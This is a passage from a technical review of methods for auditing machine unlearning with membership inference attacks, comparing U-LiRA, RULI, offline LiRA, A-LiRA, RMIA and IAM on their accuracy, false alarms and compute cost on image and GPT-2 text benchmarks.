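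When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of pre-training, the finished model had not memorised them. An auditor therefore also needs to know when a text last appeared in training.

Hubble's standard models make unlearning easier to judge, because they approximate a model retrained without the inserted texts. Wei and colleagues used this comparison to test three unlearning methods on the largest model. The forget set was half of the texts inserted 256 times, and the model was supposed to keep the other half. They measured how well the model predicted the book passages and whether it could pick the right personal details for the biographies. None of the methods brought the model's performance on the forget set down to the standard model's level while leaving the rest intact. All of them also damaged the model's memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

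An auditor who uses these models has to pay only for the unlearning runs and the queries, not for pre-training. But U-LiRA needs more than one model trained with the texts and one trained without them. The unlearning test also covers only texts that the model was trained on 256 times, so it provides no evidence about a person whose details appeared once. Even before unlearning, the four attacks could barely detect such details.

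More recent work still relies on attacks of this kind. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) measures leakage with membership attacks that use only a model's outputs, and leaves attacks tailored to the unlearning method to future work. It also argues that even retraining from scratch cannot prove to outsiders that the data is gone, so developers should design unlearning systems to produce evidence that outsiders can check.

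## RULI: fewer shadow models and chosen targets

RULI (Rectified Unlearning via Likelihood Inference) is a per-example attack that needs far fewer unlearning runs than U-LiRA. Naderloui and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The auditor trains 90 shadow models and tests a small set of examples, chosen in advance to include those most likely to leak. RULI has two tests, while U-LiRA has one. The privacy test measures whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on an example. The efficacy test measures whether the model's output on that example could have come from a retrained model.

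### Two tests and four distributions

For each example, the auditor collects scores from shadow models in four situations. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Unlearning Efficacy and Privacy Evaluation*, the slides for their conference talk, name them as follows:

- *In*: models that trained on the example, before any unlearning
- *Out*: models that never trained on it, before any unlearning
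- *Unlearn*: models that trained on it and then unlearned it
- *Held-out*: models that never trained on it but have unlearned other examples

The Out scores show how a retrained model would behave. The two tests compare the Unlearn scores with different alternatives:

Λ_privacy = p(score | Unlearn) / p(score | Held-out)

Λ_efficacy = p(score | Unlearn) / p(score | Out)

The privacy ratio suits an outsider who can query only the unlearned model. Since that model has already been through unlearning, the outsider has to decide whether an example was forgotten or held out. The efficacy ratio compares an unlearned model with a hypothetical retrained one. Naderloui and colleagues regard this as a check for model providers and users, since a real attacker could not run it.

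The results can differ because unlearning often lowers a model's confidence on examples outside the forget set too. Suppose the scores for two pictures have the following means, all with a standard deviation of 0.5:

| | Out | Held-out | Unlearn | Privacy test accuracy | Efficacy test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 84% |
| Picture B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 84% | 50% |

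An outsider cannot tell whether picture A was unlearned or was never in the training data. But the unlearned model still behaves quite differently on A than a retrained model does, so A's low score comes from general damage to the model and is not evidence that A was removed. On picture B, the unlearned model behaves just as a retrained one would, yet the outsider can distinguish B from unseen pictures because unlearning lowered their scores and left B's unchanged.

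### The mismatch in U-LiRA

Naderloui and colleagues object that U-LiRA makes the wrong comparison for a privacy attack because it compares forgotten examples with retrained models. In a third picture, the means are 3 for Out, 2 for Unlearn and 1 for Held-out. An attacker who practised on Unlearn and Out would put the cutoff at 2.5 and call everything below it forgotten. They would be right about 84% of the forgotten cases but wrong about nearly every held-out case, for an average accuracy of 42%. With the held-out scores, they would put the cutoff at 1.5, call everything above it forgotten, and be right 84% of the time.

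The objection applies to U-LiRA's algorithm as written and to the PaLM 2 experiment, but not to the main CIFAR-10 experiment, whose never-seen scores were effectively held-out scores.

### How 90 models cover every target

1. The auditor fixes a set of target examples. Only these change roles from one shadow model to the next.
2. For each shadow model, they randomly divide the targets into three equal groups. The model trains on the first group and later unlearns it, trains on the second and keeps it, and never trains on the third.
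3. They record the scores on the targets, run the unlearning algorithm once, and record the scores again.
4. After 90 models, they estimate the distributions for each target and calculate the two ratios for the model under test.

Each target has each role in about a third of the shadow models, so Naderloui and colleagues count N/3 scores per distribution from N models, or 30 from 90. The efficacy test needs no extra shadow models, because the same model supplies an Out score before unlearning and a Held-out score afterwards for a target it never trained on.

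Fixing the targets lets an auditor collect forgotten scores for each target in fewer unlearning runs. With 1,200 targets, each run forgets 400, so every three runs give one forgotten score per target. In the CIFAR-10 audit with U-LiRA, a given dog picture was in the forget set about once in 25 runs. The forget set also stays small, at 0.8% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Because each model unlearns only once, a target's 30 forgotten scores come from 30 separate training runs, whereas U-LiRA reused each trained model 40 times.

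RULI estimates each distribution with a kernel density, which puts a small smooth bump on every observed score and averages the bumps. Unlike LiRA, it does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. This fits skewed or two-peaked scores better, but 30 scores give little information about rare values.

### Finding the vulnerable examples

Randomly drawn targets give an attack little to find, because many examples are hard to identify even before unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues therefore start with an ordinary LiRA run. The examples whose In and Out scores lie far apart are *vulnerable*, and those whose scores largely overlap are *protected*. The auditor then builds a target set from both kinds. datasec-lab's *RULI*, the code released with the paper, offers four choices:

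| Setting | Targets |
|---|---|
| Class-wise | Random examples from one class, as in the U-LiRA audit of dogs |
| Selective | Random examples from the whole dataset |
| Mixed | Vulnerable and protected examples in equal numbers |
| Canary | Vulnerable and random examples in equal numbers, for the privacy test only |

Naderloui and colleagues found that forget sets mixing vulnerable and protected examples were the best at exposing leaks, usually revealing more than forget sets containing only vulnerable ones.

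The likely reason is that no single stopping point suits both kinds of example, as with the dogs in the U-LiRA audit. If every example needs a large change, the developer can unlearn for longer. Consistent with this explanation, Naderloui and colleagues suggest that developers group examples that the model memorised to a similar degree and unlearn the groups one after another.

Du and colleagues also picked targets likely to leak, but theirs were mislabeled texts they had planted. RULI's vulnerable examples are ordinary members of the dataset, so each could belong to a real person who might ask for erasure.

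### What the attack costs

Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model when there are 1,200 targets. U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much as training one shadow model, or 7.5 times as much as RULI.

The figure of 36 seems too low for 90 shadow models, because training 90 models takes 90 times as much computing as training one. It would fit 30 models if each unlearning run took a fifth as long as training (30 × 1.2 = 36). By the same formula, 90 models would take 108, a 2.5-fold saving over 270.

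Neither figure includes the search for vulnerable examples. The sample command in datasec-lab's instructions for CIFAR-10 trains 128 models for that step, more than the 90 for the attack itself. Adding 128 to 108 gives 236, which is close to the estimate for U-LiRA. But an auditor running U-LiRA on vulnerable targets would need to do the same search.

The table compares RULI with the CIFAR-10 audit by Hayes and colleagues to show where the saving comes from. It uses the earlier timing for SCRUB, 7.4 times faster than retraining, and counts only the shadow half of the U-LiRA audit.

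| | Trainings | Unlearning runs | Total, in retrainings | Examples covered | Retrainings per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULI, vulnerable examples already known | 90 | 90 | 102 | 1,200 | 0.09 |
| RULI with the LiRA search | 218 | 90 | 230 | 1,200 | 0.19 |
| U-LiRA | 128 | 5,120 | 820 | 5,000 | 0.16 |

RULI takes much less computing than U-LiRA in total, but slightly more per example once the search is included. It collects 30 scores per distribution, where U-LiRA collected 128. Most of the reduction therefore comes from testing fewer examples with fewer scores each, which is reasonable if the auditor has picked the right examples.

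The auditor needs to do the search only once for a given dataset and training procedure, no matter how many unlearning methods they test. They can also reuse the 90 trained models if they save a copy of each before unlearning, but a new set of targets requires new models.

datasec-lab also supplies ready-made lists of vulnerable and protected examples for three image collections, along with stored shadow-model scores for two of them. Researchers who use these benchmarks can skip most of the computing, but a company auditing a model trained on its own customers' data cannot.

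Sun and colleagues took 41 minutes to train one ResNet-18 shadow model on CIFAR-100, and under six seconds to run RULI's scoring step with eight shadow models. At 41 minutes each, training the 90 models one after another would take about 62 hours, and training all 218 would take about six days. Naderloui and colleagues accept that RULI is not feasible for foundation models, the very large models that developers adapt to many uses.

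### What changed on CIFAR-10

The most useful experiment in the paper separates the effect of target choice from that of the rest of the attack. Naderloui and colleagues ran their own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB on CIFAR-10, then changed only the targets, and finally switched to full RULI.

| Attack | Targets | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Original choice | 1.13% |
| U-LiRA | Same as RULI's | 8.6% |
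| RULI | Vulnerable and protected | 11.8% |

Guessing gives 1%, so with the original targets an auditor would have concluded that SCRUB left almost nothing for an attack to detect. The new targets account for 7.5 of the 10.7 percentage points between the first and last rows, or about 70%. RULI's other changes, including the kernel densities, add the remaining 3.2 points.

An auditor with a working U-LiRA set-up could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing different examples. Earlier audits that used random examples may have missed leaks for the same reason.

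U-LiRA slightly outperformed RULI against the sparsity method when both used the same targets. This one result could be noise, but it suggests that the advantage of RULI's statistics depends on the unlearning method.

The baseline also needs some caution because Naderloui and colleagues reimplemented U-LiRA themselves, and Hayes and colleagues published no figure comparable to the 1.13%. The comparison between the first two rows is safer than the comparison with RULI, since any flaw in the reimplementation would affect both of those rows.

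The leak persisted when vulnerable examples (canaries) made up only 5% of the target set instead of half. In this CIFAR-10 test, Naderloui and colleagues report that RULI had an accuracy of 68.5% and a true-positive rate of 8.7% at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Larger images and text

Naderloui and colleagues also tested a model closer to current practice. They took Swin-small, an image model pretrained on a large collection, fine-tuned it on TinyImageNet, and unlearned less than 1% of the data. The evaluation used 250 unlearned images and 250 that the model had never trained on. They assumed that the developer could find the best settings for each unlearning request, which favours the unlearning methods.

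In the two privacy results that Naderloui and colleagues highlight, the attack was about 12.6% and 19.5% more successful against unlearned models than against retrained ones, and the privacy risk was 6.3 and 10.9 times as high. In the efficacy test, they could distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones with up to 69% accuracy. The multiples are less precise than they look because, with 250 unseen images, a 1% false-positive rate allows only two false positives.

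For text, they used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and unlearned only the last seven words of a passage. One example is the end of a sentence that gives the year a town's development programme began. In datasec-lab's sample script, the shadow models are copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned for five epochs and then made to unlearn the passages with NPO for 15.

### RULI with random targets

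Later work shows that RULI can also find large leaks without chosen targets, at least when the forget set is large. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) unlearned a random 20% of CIFAR-10's training pictures with each of 12 methods. They compared RULI with a likelihood-ratio attack that tests for ordinary membership and ignores unlearning. The table gives both attacks' best accuracy for some of the methods.

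| Method | Attack that ignores unlearning | RULI |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 52.4% | 64.5% |
| SCRUB | 52.2% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.1% | 70.0% |
| Sparsity | 53.1% | 70.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 51.0% | 87.7% |
| SalUn | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Influence unlearning estimates how much the forgotten pictures contributed to the model's weights and subtracts that contribution. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

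SalUn shows that a similar average accuracy can hide large differences on single pictures. The model classified 95.3% of the forgotten pictures correctly, close to the retrained model's 93.7%. But when Xiao and colleagues compared the distribution of scores for single pictures over many runs, SalUn's distributions hardly overlapped with those from retraining. RULI could use that difference because it models what unlearning does to each picture. The other attack relied on forgotten pictures having the high scores of ordinary members, and almost none did.

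RULI was much more accurate against gradient ascent and SalUn than the 68.5% it reached in the canary test, even though the targets were random. The forget set had 10,000 pictures, about 25 times as many as the 400 in the earlier calculation, and unlearning that many may change a model in ways that are easier to detect. So the result may not apply to a company that receives a handful of erasure requests.

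The leak was smaller on text. RULI's accuracy was between 51.9% and 58.4% against five methods that each unlearned a third of the WikiText-103 sequences from GPT-2.

Xiao and colleagues also propose SALA, a method for resisting such attacks. It pushes the model's score on each forgotten example towards the Out distribution for that example, and it reduced RULI's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 52.2%. The full version gets its distributions from 64 shadow models, so the developer has to do much of the auditor's computing in advance. SALA also optimises almost the same quantity that RULI measures. A low RULI score is therefore weaker evidence for SALA than for a method designed without those distributions.

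### Whom the scores describe

As with the mislabelled comments, RULI's results on chosen targets do not measure the risk to an average person. If half of the targets were vulnerable and all the correct accusations in the SCRUB experiment were against them, the attacker identified about 24% of the vulnerable examples. If only one person in 50 in the whole dataset were that vulnerable, and the attacker did no better than guessing on everyone else, the true-positive rate over the whole dataset would be about 1.5% for the same model.

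*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, which shares four authors with the RULI paper, draws its examples at random, on the grounds that a realistic attacker neither knows nor controls which examples a developer unlearns. It treats a forget set of the most vulnerable examples as a worst case.

The argument is reasonable for estimating how much an outsider could learn from a typical deletion. It is a weaker reason to leave vulnerable people out of an audit, since they can also ask for erasure and have the most to lose if it fails.

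RULI also raises false alarms about individual examples. Sun and colleagues used it to classify removed images after full retraining, when all of them should have counted as never seen. In the settings they tabulate, with 16 to 64 shadow models, RULI still labelled between 10% and 27% of the images as members. An auditor who wants to know whether one person's data is gone should therefore run the same test on retrained models before treating a positive result as a failure of unlearning. The preliminary LiRA run estimates the vulnerability of every example in the dataset, so it can help the auditor choose which requests need this extra test.

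## Likelihood-ratio attacks with fewer models to train

LiRA, U-LiRA and RULI all need many shadow models trained on the example in question. Three other attacks take less compute because they need few or no such models. Offline LiRA uses none, A-LiRA replaces most of them with altered copies of the example, and RMIA compares the example with other examples.

### Online and offline attacks

An *online* attack uses shadow models trained with and without the queried example. An attacker who learns which example to test only after training these models has to train more of them. An *offline* attack uses only models trained without the example, so the attacker can train them in advance. It measures how unusual the target's output would be for such a model.

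In the offline version of LiRA by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker fits one Gaussian to the never-seen scores, with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out. They then calculate

offline score = 1 − Pr[Z > φ(p)], where Z follows N(μ_out, σ_out²)

Here φ(p) is the target's logit score on the example. An offline score near 1 means few models that weren't trained on the example would be this confident, so the attacker answers "member".

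In the earlier worked example, models that never saw the picture score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A target score of 1.8 is 1.6 standard deviations above that average, so the offline score is 0.945, meaning that 5.5% of models that never saw the picture would score higher.

The attacker no longer knows how models score after unlearning the picture. When those models averaged 2, a score of 1.8 made the target 3.3 times as likely to have unlearned the picture as never to have seen it. If they had averaged 4, the same score would favour "never seen" by more than 4,000 to 1. The offline score is 0.945 in both cases.

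The test is also one-sided, so it misses unlearning that has gone too far. If models that unlearned the picture average −1, a typical one has an offline score of about 0.00003, and the attacker confidently gives the wrong answer. An auditor could also flag unusually low scores, but would have to split the allowed false positives between the two ends of the curve. For the original picture, this lowers the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 37% to 28%.

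Researchers disagree about how much weaker the offline version is. Carlini and colleagues gave both versions the same number of shadow models and found that the offline true-positive rate was at most 20% lower at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and got much weaker results. In their tests on CIFAR-10, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.552 with 127 models, and online LiRA had an AUC of 0.720 with 254.

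The offline attack doesn't always reduce the number of models to train. If shadow models train on random halves of a fixed dataset, every example in it already has some models that trained on it and some that didn't. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compares the online and offline versions on the same 20 shadow models, and the offline version leaves out the scores from models that trained on the example. An auditor who knows the forget set in advance is in a similar position, and the offline attack mainly saves them unlearning runs.

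### Offline LiRA for unlearning

Grimes and colleagues proposed offline LiRA for unlearning as an alternative to an audit with 2.56 million unlearning runs. The shadow models are trained without the forgotten example, so only the model under test has to go through unlearning. An auditor can therefore use the same shadow models for every unlearning method and every setting. Training 128 of them at six minutes each takes about 13 hours and only has to be done once. The U-LiRA audit on CIFAR-10, by comparison, needed 5,120 unlearning runs on its shadow models for each method.

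Grimes and colleagues describe offline LiRA as weaker than online LiRA but much stronger than logistic regression on losses, and recommend it when the online version would take too much computing. However, theirs is a short workshop paper with preliminary results, and it includes no scores for offline LiRA. Its only graph shows the accuracy of the unlearned models.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues' results on ordinary models support only part of the claim. On CIFAR-10, a loss threshold with no shadow models had an AUC of 0.582, better than offline LiRA's 0.552. But at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, offline LiRA identified 1.4% of members, while the loss threshold identified 0.01%. Offline LiRA may therefore be worse than a simple attack at measuring the average leak but much better at finding the few people who are clearly exposed.

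The attack has another weakness when its shadow models have not been through unlearning, because they then supply what RULI calls Out scores instead of held-out scores. In the RULI example, an unlearned model scores picture B just as a retrained one would, so offline LiRA would miss it, although a comparison with held-out scores would detect it.

An auditor could fix this by unlearning one set of other examples from each shadow model. One unlearning run per model would be enough, because it gives a held-out score for every example the model never saw. For SCRUB, training 128 shadow models and running unlearning once on each would take about as much computing as 145 retrainings, compared with 820 for the shadow half of the U-LiRA audit.

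The reduction in training is largest when a developer unlearns data repeatedly. Grimes and colleagues point out that a company that deletes its original model must apply each new request to an already unlearned model. They tested such sequences on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, removing another 1% of the training data in each of about 40 rounds. One method, Bad-T, soon reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, while others maintained or improved it.

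In an online attack, the shadow models would have to go through the same kind of sequence. At 5,120 runs per round, 40 rounds would take about 205,000 runs, while offline LiRA needs only the developer's own 40 runs.

### A-LiRA: altered copies instead of extra models

Gu and colleagues designed A-LiRA, short for augmentation-based LiRA, to keep both of LiRA's distributions without training hundreds of models. It works as follows:

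1. The auditor trains one shadow model on the full dataset and another on the same data without the example.
2. They make 100 altered copies of the example by flipping, rotating and shifting it.
3. They record both models' logit scores on the copies and fit a Gaussian to each set.
4. They run the copies through the target model and take the highest score.
5. They divide the height of the first Gaussian at that score by the height of the second, and answer "member" if the ratio is above a threshold.

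The copies are an imperfect substitute for more models. They show how one model's confidence varies between versions of a picture, whereas LiRA measures how confidence varies between training runs. If the single model trained without the picture is unusually confident about it, more copies won't correct the error. The ratio in the last step is also not a true likelihood ratio, because it compares the highest of 100 scores with curves that describe single scores. The auditor corrects for this by setting the threshold on additional models whose training data they know.

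On average, A-LiRA did about as well as online LiRA:

| Measure | A-LiRA | Online LiRA | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, CIFAR-10 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.663 |
| AUC, CIFAR-100 | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.833 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| TPR at 1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | 26.8% | 25.4% | 19.3% |
| GPU-hours per example, CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 4.76 | 0.17 |
| GPU-hours per example, CIFAR-100 | 0.57 | 4.84 | 0.13 |

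All of these models were ResNet-18s. In a further test on models retrained without the forget set, A-LiRA and online LiRA again gave similar results, while offline LiRA detected fewer of the examples at risk. Gu and colleagues did not compare A-LiRA with U-LiRA on inexactly unlearned models. The comparison matters because A-LiRA's first shadow model was trained on the example but did not unlearn it. The auditor can lower the threshold to allow for partial forgetting, but the attack still relies on forgotten examples scoring higher than unseen ones.

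### The bill for 1,000 examples

Gu and colleagues put the cost of online LiRA at 4.8 GPU-hours per example and A-LiRA's saving at 88.3%. For 1,000 examples:

- Online LiRA takes 4.8 × 1,000 = 4,800 GPU-hours, or 200 days on one GPU.
- A-LiRA takes 4,800 × (1 − 0.883) ≈ 560 GPU-hours, or about 23 days.

But if all the examples shared one set of 512 shadow models, as in the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, online LiRA would take about 4.8 GPU-hours in total, less than a hundredth of the time A-LiRA takes. Gu and colleagues tried training shadow models on random halves of the data and rejected the approach because it made the attack less effective, though they don't report by how much. Carlini and colleagues got their strong results with models trained this way, so the 88.3% reduction shouldn't be taken as relative to LiRA as researchers normally run it.

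A-LiRA could share models too. Training 512 models takes 4.8 hours, or about 34 seconds each. Gu and colleagues trained 30 models with the example and, it seems, 30 without it to set the threshold. Training those 60 and the two shadow models would take about 35 minutes, close to the reported 0.53 hours, so nearly all of the time goes into setting the threshold. An auditor who reused the threshold models and the model trained on the full dataset would need only one new model per example, or about 10 GPU-hours for 1,000 examples, which is still twice the GPU time of shared online LiRA.

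### Auditing differentially private models

Gu and colleagues used A-LiRA to audit unlearning in models trained with differential privacy. As in certified unlearning, a privacy budget ε limits an attacker's true-positive rate on any example to e^ε times the false-positive rate, ignoring δ. With ε = 2, the limit is about 7.4 times the false-positive rate.

The audit tested three unlearning methods, including SalUn, and checked whether forgotten examples became safer and whether retained examples stayed within the budget. It estimated the risk to each example by training 500 models on random halves of the data and unlearning the forget set from those that had trained on it. A-LiRA's two shadow models per example are therefore only part of the training the audit requires.

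With budgets of 2 and 6, every forgotten example became safer. But all three methods pushed some retained examples over the budget, and more of them when the forget set held the riskiest examples. This is plausible because the guarantee covers only the original training, and no longer applies if an unlearning method reuses the training data without adding noise.

The number of violations is less certain. The paper's written criterion compares the ratio of true to false positives with ε, but it should compare the ratio's logarithm. With ε = 2, it would count a ratio of 3 as a violation, although the guarantee allows ratios up to 7.4. The estimates are also noisy, because Gu and colleagues take the highest ratio over all thresholds, using about 250 models trained on each example and 250 not trained on it. Three true positives and one false positive are enough to give a ratio of 3.

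### RMIA: comparison with other examples

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA (Robust Membership Inference Attack) for attackers who can train only one or two shadow models, which they call reference models. It tests whether the target model's confidence, relative to that of the reference models, is higher for an example than for other examples from the same source.

For an example x and a comparison example z, the attacker calculates

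LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | target) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | target) / Pr(z)]

Pr(x | target) is the target's confidence in the right label for x, and Pr(x) is the reference models' average confidence in it. The attacker computes the ratio for many comparison examples. The final score is the share of them for which the ratio is at least γ, which the attacker sets at 1 or slightly above.

Suppose the target gives x a confidence of 86% and the reference models average 73%, a ratio of 1.18. For one comparison example, the figures are 60% and 58%, a ratio of 1.03. LR is 1.18 / 1.03 ≈ 1.14, which exceeds γ = 1, so this comparison counts towards membership. If 95% of the comparisons do so, the score is 0.95. With γ = 1, labelling every example that scores at least 0.95 as a member should give a false-positive rate of about 5%.

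RMIA needs few reference models because it uses only their average confidence, while LiRA must also estimate the spread. RMIA uses comparison examples to determine how large an increase in confidence is unusual. This requires more queries but no extra training. It needs many of these examples. In one test with 254 reference models, the AUC was 0.587 with 25 comparison examples, 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000.

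The online version averages over equal numbers of reference models trained on x and models not trained on x. The offline version uses only models not trained on x, and scales their average up to compensate for leaving out the others. The table gives AUCs on ordinary CIFAR-10 models.

| Reference models | RMIA, offline | LiRA, offline | RMIA, online | LiRA, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.532 | – | – |
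| 2 | 0.701 | 0.544 | – | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.546 | – | 0.670 |
| 127 | 0.717 | 0.552 | – | – |
| 254 | – | – | 0.723 | 0.720 |

With one reference model, RMIA's AUC was close to the best that either attack reached with 254. More models mainly helped it identify members at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, offline RMIA identified 1.2% of members with one model and 4.2% with 127. RMIA also still outperformed the other attacks when its reference models had trained on a different image collection from the target. An auditor may therefore be able to use an existing model as the reference instead of training one.

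### When LiRA overtakes RMIA

Zarifzadeh and colleagues say that RMIA beats LiRA at any compute budget, but their results with 254 models are close to a tie. In that setting, online LiRA had a slightly higher AUC on CIFAR-100 (0.915) than RMIA (0.910).

On language models, LiRA overtakes RMIA when there are enough reference models. Hayes and colleagues compared online versions of the two attacks in their 2025 study, on a model with 140 million parameters. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had 0.678 and RMIA, which had stopped improving, had 0.658. LiRA also did better with only one or two reference models, the setting RMIA was designed for.

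RMIA is also limited at low false-positive rates. With 10,000 comparison examples, its score changes in steps of 1 in 10,000, so it can't separate members from non-members more finely than that. Hayes and colleagues increased the number of examples to 300,000 on a smaller model, which helped, but LiRA still identified more members at low false-positive rates. Among offline attacks, RMIA beat LiRA both at low false-positive rates and in AUC.

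Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues cite similar evidence from another comparison, in which LiRA found many more vulnerable examples than RMIA at a 0.1% false-positive rate, including nearly all those RMIA found. RMIA is therefore a reasonable choice for an auditor who can train about four to 16 models, and perhaps for one who can train only one or two on images. LiRA is the safer choice for an auditor who can train more than 100 models.

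### RMIA on unlearned models

Several researchers have run RMIA on unlearned models. U-LiRA applies unlearning to its shadow models, but none of the tests below apply it to RMIA's reference models. RMIA therefore still uses high confidence as the sign of membership, and would tend to miss examples on which unlearning has lowered the model's confidence too far.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, ran RMIA and LiRA on CIFAR-100 models retrained without 500 random images. They trained one shadow model, and for the online versions they used the original model as the model that had seen the forgotten data. The auditor already has the original model, so an online attack need not require more training than an offline one. They also argue that offline attacks tend to classify easy examples as training data even when the model never saw them.

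Sun and colleagues also ran both attacks in the retraining test that produced RULI's false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with 64 shadow models, RMIA wrongly labelled 33% of the removed pictures as members, and LiRA wrongly labelled 12%. On a vision transformer, RMIA wrongly labelled 85%.

These results are probably weak evidence about RMIA itself. In calibration for the vision transformer, it missed 85% of members and wrongly labelled 86% of non-members as members. Reversing all its answers would have made it right about 86% of the time, so its answers were strongly related to membership, but in the wrong direction. An error in the set-up seems more likely than a weakness in the method, especially since RMIA did about as well as LiRA in one of the other settings.

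Low AUCs on inexactly unlearned models need similar care. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports AUCs close to 0.5 for its own method, LOFT, under RMIA with one reference model and LiRA with 32 shadow models. But under LiRA, the retrained model had an AUC near zero. The paper suggests that this model could not discriminate between pictures of the classes it had never learned, but an inability to discriminate would give an AUC near 0.5. An AUC near zero means the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, in the wrong direction.

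This may be because half of the shadow models trained on the forgotten pictures, but none trained on the unseen test pictures used for comparison. LiRA's two curves would then differ much more for the forgotten pictures than for the test pictures, whatever the target model had learned. The LiRA result for LOFT is therefore weak evidence of unlearning. The RMIA result avoids this problem because its one reference model trained on neither group.

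*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) uses simplified versions of both attacks on image-retrieval models, with several retrained models as references. Its RMIA score is the average loss of the retrained models on an example minus the target's loss, with no comparison examples. Its version of offline U-LiRA divides the same difference by the spread of the retrained models' losses. On Market-1501, a collection of pedestrian photographs, the RMIA result was 0.467 for the unlearned model and 0.446 for a retrained one, both slightly below chance. The paper acknowledges that these attacks are adaptations, so the low results don't measure how the unlearned model would fare against full RMIA.

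## Audits that avoid training many shadow models

Some audits avoid training most of the shadow models that likelihood-ratio attacks need. They use the model from before unlearning as a reference, or measure the forget set as a whole instead of testing single examples.

### Why a membership attack may be the wrong tool

Wang and colleagues make three objections to auditing unlearning with membership attacks. The first is that offline attacks misclassify easy unseen pictures as training data. They tested 128 shadow models on 30,000 CIFAR-100 pictures that were not in the models' training data, and the average confidence was at least 90% on 27.5% of the pictures. An auditor could conclude that unlearning had failed on such a picture when the model would be just as confident without having trained on it.

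The second objection is that online attacks train new models for each example, so the computation they need grows with the number of queries. This is only partly right, because LiRA can share one set of models across a whole dataset. But training even that shared set takes far more computation than retraining the model once, and inexact unlearning is meant to avoid retraining.

The third objection is that a yes-or-no answer cannot show partial forgetting. A likelihood ratio is graded, but it measures the strength of the evidence, not how much the model retains. Suppose models score an average of 5 on a picture if they trained on it, 2 if they then unlearned it and 1 if they never saw it. Unlearning has moved the average score three quarters of the way from 5 to 1. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, an attacker can tell whether a model unlearned the picture or never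 saw it 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker would almost always be right, even though unlearning moved the average score by the same amount.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also question the usual emphasis on low false-positive rates. An attack tuned for low false-positive rates is good at identifying a few people who were certainly in the data. An auditor handling erasure requests needs to confirm that people are out of the data, while rarely clearing someone whose data still affects the model. Two attacks with the same AUC can differ greatly on this second task. Both tasks matter, since the first measures what an attacker could expose and the second measures how safely a company can close a request.

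### IAM: a scale from never seen to fully learned

Wang and colleagues' alternative is Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM). It needs the unlearned model, the original model and at least one shadow model that never trained on the example. It works as follows:

1. The auditor queries all the models on the example and converts each confidence p into a response, r = −log(−log p). This gives 1.2 for a confidence of 73%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%, so it spreads out differences near 100%.
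2. They place m evenly spaced levels between each shadow model's response and the original model's. The experiments used 100 levels.
3. At each level except the last, they fit a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to the responses. They then calculate qᵢ, the probability that a response at level i would be lower than the unlearned model's.
4. They average these probabilities, giving more weight to the levels near the original model:

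score = (1 × q₁ + 2 × q₂ + … + (m − 1) × qₘ₋₁) / (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1))

A score near 0 means the model treats the example as unseen, and a score near 1 means it still treats it as training data.

Take a picture to which the original model gives a confidence of 99%. The shadow models' average response is 1.16, which corresponds to 73%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The unlearned model gives 86%, a response of 1.89. With five levels:

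| Level | Average response | Chance that a response is below 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (never seen) | 1.16 | 92% |
| 2 | 2.02 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0% |
| 4 | 3.74 | 0% |

The score is (1 × 0.92 + 2 × 0.42) / 10 ≈ 0.18, so the model has forgotten most of the picture. If its confidence were 98%, the score would be 0.96.

With only one shadow model, the auditor cannot measure how responses to this picture vary between models. IAM instead uses the spread of that one model's responses across different examples. This is a rough substitute, because responses to some pictures vary much more between training runs than responses to others. IAM also adds two small constants to the formula for r to keep r from becoming infinite when a confidence is close to 0% or 100%.

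The lowest score on IAM's scale means "never seen". If unlearning pushed the confidence in this picture down to 5%, IAM would score it 0, the best possible result, although U-LiRA could recognise the picture by its abnormally low confidence. Wang and colleagues do look for what they call over-unlearning, but they use the term for damage to retained examples.

### IAM against LiRA and RMIA

The main test used models retrained without 500 random examples. Each audit was scored on how well it distinguished the removed examples from the retained ones, so a high AUC means that the audit works, not that the model leaks. Every audit used one shadow model, except for the loss threshold, which needs none. The online attacks also used the original model.

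| Audit | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.632 | 0.805 | 0.682 |
| Offline LiRA | 0.540 | 0.777 | 0.587 |
| Online LiRA | 0.634 | 0.879 | 0.685 |
| Online RMIA | 0.641 | 0.874 | 0.672 |
| IAM | 0.671 | 0.909 | 0.710 |

(CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.)

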